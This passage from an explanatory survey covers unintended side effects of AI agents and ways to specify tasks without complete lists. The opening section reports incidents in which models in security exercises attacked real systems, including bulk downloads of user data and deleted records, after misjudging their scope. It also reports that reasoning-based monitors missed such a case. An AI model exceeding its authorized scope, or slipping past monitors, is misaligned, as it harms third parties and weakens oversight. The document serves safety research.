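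Anthropic studied those three cases in depth, partly by restarting the models from points in the original runs and changing the information in front of them:

| Model | What it assumed | What happened when it had better information |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Mythos 5 | The internet it had reached was simulated | It kept attacking when the evidence was clearer, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous |
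| An internal research model | It had reached a full replica of the internet | It stopped once it realized its mistake, but continued in most of the reruns |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | A real company was part of the exercise | It attacked significantly less often when there were clues that nobody had authorized this |

Claude Opus 4.7 recognized that the company was real but assumed it was a permitted target because it shared a name with the fictional company and was reachable from the exercise. It downloaded users' data in bulk and deleted records. More accurate information about the target would not have prevented this, because the model was wrong about the scope of its task. An explicit list of permitted systems might have, given how the model responded to clues about authorization.

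Correcting the facts made little difference with Mythos 5 until they were beyond doubt, much as in the UK AISI replay. The internal research model is the best example of a false assumption causing harm, because it stopped the attack right after discovering that the assumption was false. The reruns suggest that it stopped partly by luck, though.

Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts for similar cases and found no others as severe. It believes none of the four would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. But when it recreated the Mythos 5 case in a simulation, its newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, still took a severely harmful action about 30% of the time, compared with about 80% for Mythos 5. Before doing so, they always stated that the environment was simulated, which was true this time, so it's hard to say how they would act in a real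 one.

Anthropic also tested whether its monitoring would have caught the original attacks. Its new monitors that block actions as they happen reliably caught this kind of behavior. Another set of monitors, which review a model's written reasoning afterward, would have missed the Mythos 5 case because the model had written that its surroundings were simulated, and the monitor therefore treated the harm as not real. A labelling function that uses the agent's own account to determine whether a harm has occurred has the same weakness.

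## How can a task be specified without a complete list?

Many of these failures began when a list left something out, such as the systems that a security exercise was allowed to touch. Researchers have found several ways to manage with a shorter list. A designer can protect whole classes of facts, or what other people are able to do, instead of naming every harm. A program can search for exceptions before the agent starts work. The agent can ask people about the changes it might make, or notice during the task that something is wrong. These methods all still require someone to name something in advance, but what must be named varies greatly.

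### Protecting classes of facts

Weld and Etzioni proposed two kinds of standing order for agents like the one that deleted the LaTeX files. The stronger kind is called dont-disturb. For the disk task, it could be

$$\text{dont-disturb}\big(on\_tape(f) \vee file(f)\big)$$

where f stands for any file. In words, the agent must never bring about a situation in which a file that existed is neither on the disk nor on tape. This one line covers every file, so the designer doesn't have to mention the archive.

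The exact definition compares each later state with the first. Let W₀ be the initial state and W₁, …, Wₙ the states after each action in a plan. The plan satisfies dont-disturb(C) if, for every step j and every way θ of filling in the variables of C,

$$\text{if } W_0 \models C\theta \text{ then } W_j \models C\theta$$

In LTL, dont-disturb is roughly C → G C for each file separately, which is weaker than G C. Suppose the order is to keep all of one user's files hidden from other people, but one file is already readable when the agent starts. No plan can satisfy G C, whereas dont-disturb only requires the agent not to expose any more files. An agent that does nothing satisfies every dont-disturb order, and Weld and Etzioni point out that these orders can't contradict each other, however many the designer gives.

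Their planner builds a plan by adding one action at a time. Before adding an action, it compares each of the action's effects with each dont-disturb order and works out when the effect would violate the order. Deleting the file paper.tex, for instance, violates the order above if the paper isn't on tape. The planner then has four possible repairs:

1. Disavow: if the effect was already true at the start, the action does no new damage, so the planner can add it.
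2. Confront: if the effect occurs only under some condition, the planner makes sure that the condition is false when the agent acts.
3. Evade: the planner makes sure that the effect won't violate the order, in this case by copying the paper to tape.
4. Refuse: the planner leaves the action out and looks for another way to reach the goal.

Since paper.tex exists and deletion is unconditional, the agent can only evade or refuse here. If no safe plan exists, it should decline the task, because dont-disturb takes priority over the user's goal.

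The weaker order, restore, requires only that a fact true at the start be true again at the end. An agent can uncompress old mail to search it, as long as it compresses the files again afterward. Cleanup matters in another of Weld and Etzioni's scenarios, where a robot fills a pothole but leaves a steamroller and an oil slick in the middle of a busy highway. Because the user's goal takes priority over restore, the planner plans for the goal first and adds the cleanup later. The cleanup can fail if the planner has already chosen an action with irreversible effects.

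In the disk task, the order about files and tapes handles one case that the designer never considered. It lets the agent overwrite another team's tape while that team's files are still on a disk, but not if the tape holds the only copy. This works only if the designer has listed erasing the old contents as an effect of writing to a used tape, because Weld and Etzioni's planner doesn't derive indirect effects. Their order doesn't stop the agent from moving the archive to the scratch volume. The archive is still a file after the move, and the planner can't represent the nightly wipe because their theory assumes that only the agent changes the world.

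The designer also has to decide which classes to protect, because some resources are meant to be used. Weld and Etzioni note that making an omelet requires breaking some eggs. They suggest telling the agent to use as few resources as possible, but finding the plan that uses the fewest may require examining every plan.

### Protecting what others can do

A designer who can't say which facts matter might tell the agent to change as few as possible. This causes a problem if the world also changes by itself, because an agent that loses points for every difference from the initial state has a reason to prevent other people's changes. It might, for example, stop colleagues from saving new files.

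Even when nothing else is changing, counting changes is a poor way to measure harm. Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues (2022), in *Planning to Avoid Side Effects*, distinguish three kinds of side effect:

- A fluent side effect is a change to a fluent that the goal didn't ask for.
- A goal side effect occurs when another agent could have reached some goal before the plan but can't reach it afterward.
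- A policy side effect occurs when another agent's particular way of reaching a goal stops working, even if a different way remains.

In the paper's example, a truck leaves oil on every cell it touches. The direct route to the factory blocks all three of the animals' goals, so its goal score is 3. If the truck cleans three cells on the way, the beaver can still reach the tree and the raccoon can still reach the fountain, which lowers the goal score to 1. But the raccoon has to change its planned path, so this plan's policy score is 2.

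The designer can also give each goal a weight. If each weight is the probability that the next agent to act will have that goal, the plan with the lowest score is least likely to block that agent. Weights can break the tie between saving the wood for the beaver and saving the fountain for the raccoon, but someone has to supply them.

To find the plan with the lowest goal score, Klassen and colleagues turn the problem into one that ordinary cost-minimizing planners can solve. The new problem has these stages:

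1. The truck reaches its goal.
2. A special bookkeeping action records the value of every fluent.
3. One of the other agents tries to reach one of its listed goals.
4. The planner marks that goal as dealt with. This is free if the agent reached it, and otherwise costs the goal's weight.
5. Another bookkeeping action resets every fluent to its recorded value, and the next goal gets its turn.

The total cost is the goal score, so the cheapest solution begins with the truck's least obstructive plan.

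They tested this on the truck and on adapted versions of three standard planning domains, 12 problems in all. These four show how minimizing change differs from protecting goals:

| Problem | Unrequested changes, ordinary plan | Unrequested changes, fewest possible | Goals blocked, ordinary plan | Goals blocked, fewest changes | Goals blocked, goal-preserving plan |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
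| Truck and animals | 17 | 13 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Floor tiles, first version | 6 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Floor tiles, third version | 5 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Storage, third version | 14 | 10 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

Minimizing change didn't help the animals, and in the first floor-tile problem it blocked a goal that the ordinary plan had left open. The goal-preserving plans blocked none of the listed goals except in the truck problem, where some loss was unavoidable. Finding these plans took between 14 and 97 seconds, compared with about half a second for ordinary plans, even though no problem had more than four goals to protect.

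The designer has to list the other agents and their possible goals, and the model must include fluents for whatever those goals depend on. Klassen and colleagues warn that a robot protecting the listed goals could disrupt the environment further and so block goals that nobody listed. They assume that the other agents act only after the robot has finished. A scratch on a wall typically blocks nobody's goal, so it counts only if the designer lists an unscratched wall as someone's goal.

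One way to avoid listing goals is to generate them at random. Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022), in *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, consider an agent that will learn its true objective only later. They prove that the best policy until then balances the average reward over all the possible objectives against the agent's ability to pursue whichever one turns out to be right. They also test an existing method that gives the agent this reward for action a in state s:

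$$R(s,a) - \frac{\lambda}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \big|\,Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing)\,\big|$$

R is the ordinary reward, λ sets the size of the penalty, and ∅ is the action of doing nothing. Q_i(s, a) is how well the agent could do at the random objective i if it took action a now. Because the penalty compares a with ∅, the agent doesn't lose points for a change that would have happened anyway.

In one small grid world, the agent could push a crate into a corner, where it would stay forever. In another, it could bump into a pedestrian. The penalized agent avoided both. Turner and colleagues also drew 1,000 new random objectives for each world and tested how well the agent could switch to them after ten steps. It did better than an agent without the penalty on 780 objectives in the crate world, but on only 493 in the pedestrian world. The researchers are unsure why the results differ.

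This method protects the agent's own abilities, which may not be the ones that matter. Klassen and colleagues give the example of a tall robot that puts an object on a high shelf, where the robot can still reach it but shorter agents can't. Turner and colleagues add that an agent could keep its options open by preventing people from correcting it.

### Searching for exceptions before the agent starts

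Standing orders help with effects that the goal leaves out. Software engineers can find conditions that the goal leaves out through obstacle analysis, which works backward from a goal to the circumstances that would defeat it. Cailliau and van Lamsweerde, in *Integrating Exception Handling in Goal Models*, describe missing requirements as a major source of software failure, and say they often come from imagining the system too optimistically and failing to anticipate what could go wrong.

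The formal version comes from van Lamsweerde and Letier (2000), in *Handling Obstacles in Goal-Oriented Requirements Engineering*, who write goals in temporal logic. Let Dom be everything the analyst has written down about the domain. A condition O is an obstacle to the goal G if

$$\{O, Dom\} \models \neg G \qquad\text{and}\qquad \{O, Dom\} \not\models false$$

The first part means that O would make the goal fail, given what the analyst knows. The second means that this knowledge doesn't rule O out.

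One of their examples closely resembles the Warsaw landing. An aircraft should be able to use reverse thrust whenever it is moving along the runway. The software can't observe this directly, so it enables reverse thrust when the wheels are turning. The design therefore assumes

$$G(moving \rightarrow turning)$$

The analyst looks for obstacles to this assumption as follows:

1. Negate it: F(moving ∧ ¬turning). At some point the aircraft is moving along the runway but its wheels aren't turning.
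2. Look for domain knowledge about when wheels turn. They turn only if they are out, they aren't blocked, and the aircraft isn't aquaplaning (sliding on a film of water).
3. Work backward. If wheels can't turn during aquaplaning, then F(moving ∧ aquaplaning) implies the negated assumption, so it is a candidate obstacle. The other two facts give F(moving ∧ ¬wheels_out) and F(moving ∧ blocked).
4. Check that each candidate is consistent with the rest of the domain knowledge.

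The analyst can then resolve each obstacle, for example by preventing it, weakening the goal or giving the job to a different part of the system.

A set of obstacles is complete if the goal is guaranteed whenever none of them occurs. Van Lamsweerde and Letier stress that this depends on what the analyst knows. The three obstacles above are complete only if the domain knowledge also includes

$$G(moving \wedge wheels\_out \wedge \neg blocked \wedge \neg aquaplaning \rightarrow turning)$$

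According to this formula, nothing else can stop the wheels from turning. If that is false, perhaps because a fast aircraft is putting too little weight on its wheels, the list still counts as complete under the analysis. The qualification problem has therefore moved from the goal to the domain knowledge. The analysis is still useful, because an analyst may know every fact about wheels and water without noticing that together they defeat the assumption.

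Obstacle analysis finds ways a goal can fail, not cases in which nobody would want the agent to pursue it. If the goal is to keep the hospital robot out of the isolation ward, the obstacles are whatever might make it enter. A patient who collapses in the ward is not an obstacle. Van Lamsweerde and Letier regard their method as a special case of searching for conditions under which several goals conflict. That search could find the case of the collapsed patient, but only if someone had also written down the goal of treating patients who collapse.

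### Asking people which changes matter

An agent can also leave some decisions open until it knows what it might want to change. Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2018), in *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality*, sort the world's features into free (the agent may change them), locked (it may not) and unknown. The agent treats every unknown feature as locked until someone tells it otherwise. This reverses the default in a formula such as F low, where the agent may change anything the formula doesn't mention.

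In one example, a robot has to turn off a switch in an office. The quickest route crosses a clean carpet and makes it dirty. Other routes require opening a door, and some also require moving a box that might contain something fragile. To avoid asking about everything, the robot first plans as if it could change every unknown feature, which takes it across the carpet. It then plans again with the carpet off limits, then with features of the new route off limits, and so on. It finds that only the carpet, one door and two of the boxes can ever affect its choice, so it never has to ask about the third box or the exterior door.

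If the robot can ask only a few questions, it picks the set with the smallest worst-case regret, where regret is how much better it could have done by asking about a different set of features. In 1,500 randomly generated offices with ten carpets each, the algorithm chose questions as good as those from an exhaustive search, and it took less time than that search as the number of questions grew.

That algorithm assumes that the robot already has one safe route and is looking for a better one. Zhang, Durfee and Singh later dropped this assumption in *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints* (2020). The robot asks one question at a time until it finds a safe policy or proves that none exists, in which case it stops and tells the user.

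The order of the questions affects how many the robot needs to ask. Suppose both routes to the switch cross a carpet, and one also requires moving a box while the other requires opening a door. The carpet has a 50% chance of being free, and the box and the door each have a 60% chance. A robot that pursues the likeliest route and starts with its likeliest feature asks about the box or the door first, and needs 2.24 questions on average. If it starts with the carpet, it needs 1.7 on average, because a single "no" rules out both routes.

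Both methods require a complete action model and a list of every feature that might matter, in terms that the user understands. The cleanup agent can ask about the other team's tape only if its model represents what is on the tape. The user also has to know the answer, and someone who allows the agent to overwrite "tape 14" may not know what is on it.

People can sometimes notice harms that the agent couldn't have asked about. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World* (Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein, 2022) describes an agent that pushes a box across a rug without knowing that this is undesirable. A person can correct the agent or show it a better way, and the agent learns to predict which other situations would bring a penalty. It then plans again to minimize side effects, without letting performance on its main task fall by more than a fixed amount,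 called the slack.

Slack fixes one of the problems with the disk task, where the agent would do any amount of unlabelled harm for a slightly higher chance of success. If the designer allows a slack of 0.03, an agent that has learned to avoid losing data can choose the fresh tape, which succeeds with probability 0.96, over deletion, which succeeds with probability 0.99. But the agent may cause the harm before it learns the penalty, so Saisubramanian and colleagues limit their method to side effects that aren't catastrophic. The agent's state description must also be detailed enough for it to learn what went wrong.

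They propose a second method for agents whose descriptions are too limited for this. A person looks at examples of what the agent does and makes small changes to the surroundings, such as moving the rug. The agent's descriptions don't have to include rugs, but the person has to predict how the agent will behave in the rearranged room.

### Detecting a broken assumption

A designer who has written an environment assumption can have a monitor watch for violations while the agent works. This is easy for an assumption such as "the channel is never locked", because a single locked step violates it. But a monitor can never detect a violation of "the door opens infinitely often", because the door may always open later. The designer has to replace such an assumption with a deadline, and the agent will then sometimes give up just before the door opens.

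The agent also needs instructions for what to do after a violation. If a is a condition that the designer assumes at every step and B is the task, one possible specification is

$$(G\,a \rightarrow B) \;\wedge\; G(\neg a \rightarrow X\,G\,stopped)$$

The second clause takes effect as soon as the assumption *a* fails, when the first clause stops requiring anything. A program cleaning up a disk can safely stop at that point, but a road-repair robot that stops halfway leaves its steamroller in traffic. The robot needs a fallback goal, which will depend on further assumptions. If the agent can make *a* false itself, it can still avoid its task by making *a* false and then stopping. Non-conflicting synthesis prevents this only for the infinitely-often assumptions that the designer wrote down.

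A monitor can work without a list of assumptions. In *Learning to Bridge the Gap* (Li, Kumar and colleagues, 2024), a robot predicts the effects of each action and declares itself stuck when those effects don't appear, so every prediction serves as an assumption. In the paper's simplest example, the robot has to move along a row of cells and turn on a light, but the row contains a door that is missing from its planner's model. When the robot fails to move forward, it switches to a policy that learns by trial and error how to get past the door. It then returns control to the planner, and can repeat this at every door it meets.

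This check detects when an expected effect didn't happen, but not when an unexpected one did, so the robot could scratch the door and carry on. The fallback policy also earns reward only for reaching the goal, and more for doing so in fewer steps. If breaking the door were quicker than opening it, the robot would learn to break it. Li and colleagues say it would be useful to restrict the robot's actions where some are unsafe, but leave this outside the scope of their work.

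### Expanding the model after a surprise

Another response to a surprise is to correct the action model. In *Language-Augmented Symbolic Planner for Open-World Task Planning*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024) describe a robot that has to heat milk. The bottle isn't safe to put in a microwave, so the planner looks for something else to pour the milk into. Its model of pouring lacks the precondition that the target must be able to hold liquid, so the robot pours the milk onto a sandwich. A language model reads a description of the mess, suggests the missing precondition and adds it to the action model. The planner then makes a new plan with a suitable container.

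This method learns qualifications one at a time, and it corrects the model only after an action has gone wrong. It also needs a signal that something went wrong. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, an oracle with the complete action model provided that signal.

A more cautious robot tests its guesses before relying on them. Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Hypothesis-driven Model Expansion under Uncertainty for Open-World Robot Planning*, call their system HUME. It works as follows:

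1. A language model translates the instruction into a logical goal and compares it with what the robot knows, to find objects, properties and effects that the goal needs but the model lacks.
2. The language model proposes hypotheses to fill these gaps, such as "there may be a plate in the fridge", together with the conditions for testing them. The robot would have to be at the open fridge, for example.
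3. A planner makes a plan that includes the tests. Acting on an untested hypothesis carries a high cost, so the planner prefers to test first.
4. The robot carries out the plan. If a test refutes a hypothesis, the language model proposes another and the planner starts again.

When a robot using HUME had to set a microwave to defrost food for 40 seconds, it guessed that each press of a button would add ten seconds. It pressed the button, saw that the time had risen by five, corrected its model and set the right time. In simulated and real homes, both symbolic planners and language models did better when they treated hypotheses as uncertain rather than as facts. In simulation, planners that couldn't expand their models failed consistently.

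HUME identifies missing knowledge from what the goal requires. Xiao and colleagues assume that the instruction mentions every missing concept. An agent told to free up disk space would therefore form hypotheses about which files are large but have no reason to ask who owns a tape. Xiao and colleagues also note that the system may be too optimistic when a decision involves risk, because it plans as if every test will succeed and deals with failures when they occur.

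*Scaling Trusted Autonomy* (Quartey, 2026), a dissertation on robots that combine learned models with symbolic planning, takes a similar approach to building a map. The robot works out the meaning of the objects it has seen only when an instruction refers to them, so nobody has to label the whole house beforehand. It updates its model of the scene by predicting the effects of its actions, and uses the updated model for the next instruction. Its learned skills also predict which facts will become true, so a planner can notice a failure and make a new plan. Quartey cautions that these are predictions, not independent measurements, and that even a plan that is correct by construction is correct only relative to the specification, the action model and the way symbols refer to real objects.

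Most of this work expands the model so that the robot can reach its goal. A larger model can also prevent harm if the agent has a standing order that uses it. Suppose the cleanup agent must follow Weld and Etzioni's order to keep every file on disk or tape. Once it learns that writing to a used tape erases the tape's contents, it will avoid overwriting the only copy of a file, without anyone having to add a clause about the other team.

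The methods differ in what someone has to supply in advance and in what can still go wrong:

| Method | What someone has to list or supply | Gap that remains |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dont-disturb and restore | Classes of facts to protect, and every effect of every action | Harms outside those classes, unlisted effects, and changes that the agent doesn't make itself |
| Protecting other agents' goals | The other agents, their possible goals, and the relevant fluents | Harms that block no listed goal |
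| Protecting the agent's own options | The states of the world, and a range of possible objectives | Harms that affect only what others can do |
| Obstacle analysis | The goals, and knowledge of the domain | Obstacles that this knowledge doesn't imply, and cases where nobody wants the goal pursued |
| Asking before acting | A complete action model, and every feature that might matter | Changes that no feature represents, and mistaken answers |
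| Learning from feedback | A detailed enough description of the state, and people who notice harm | Harm done before the agent has learned |
| Run-time monitoring | Assumptions or predictions that the agent can check, and a safe fallback | Unexpected effects that no check covers, and damage done before detection |
| Model expansion | An instruction that mentions the missing concepts, or a signal that an action failed | Harms that don't get in the way of the goal |
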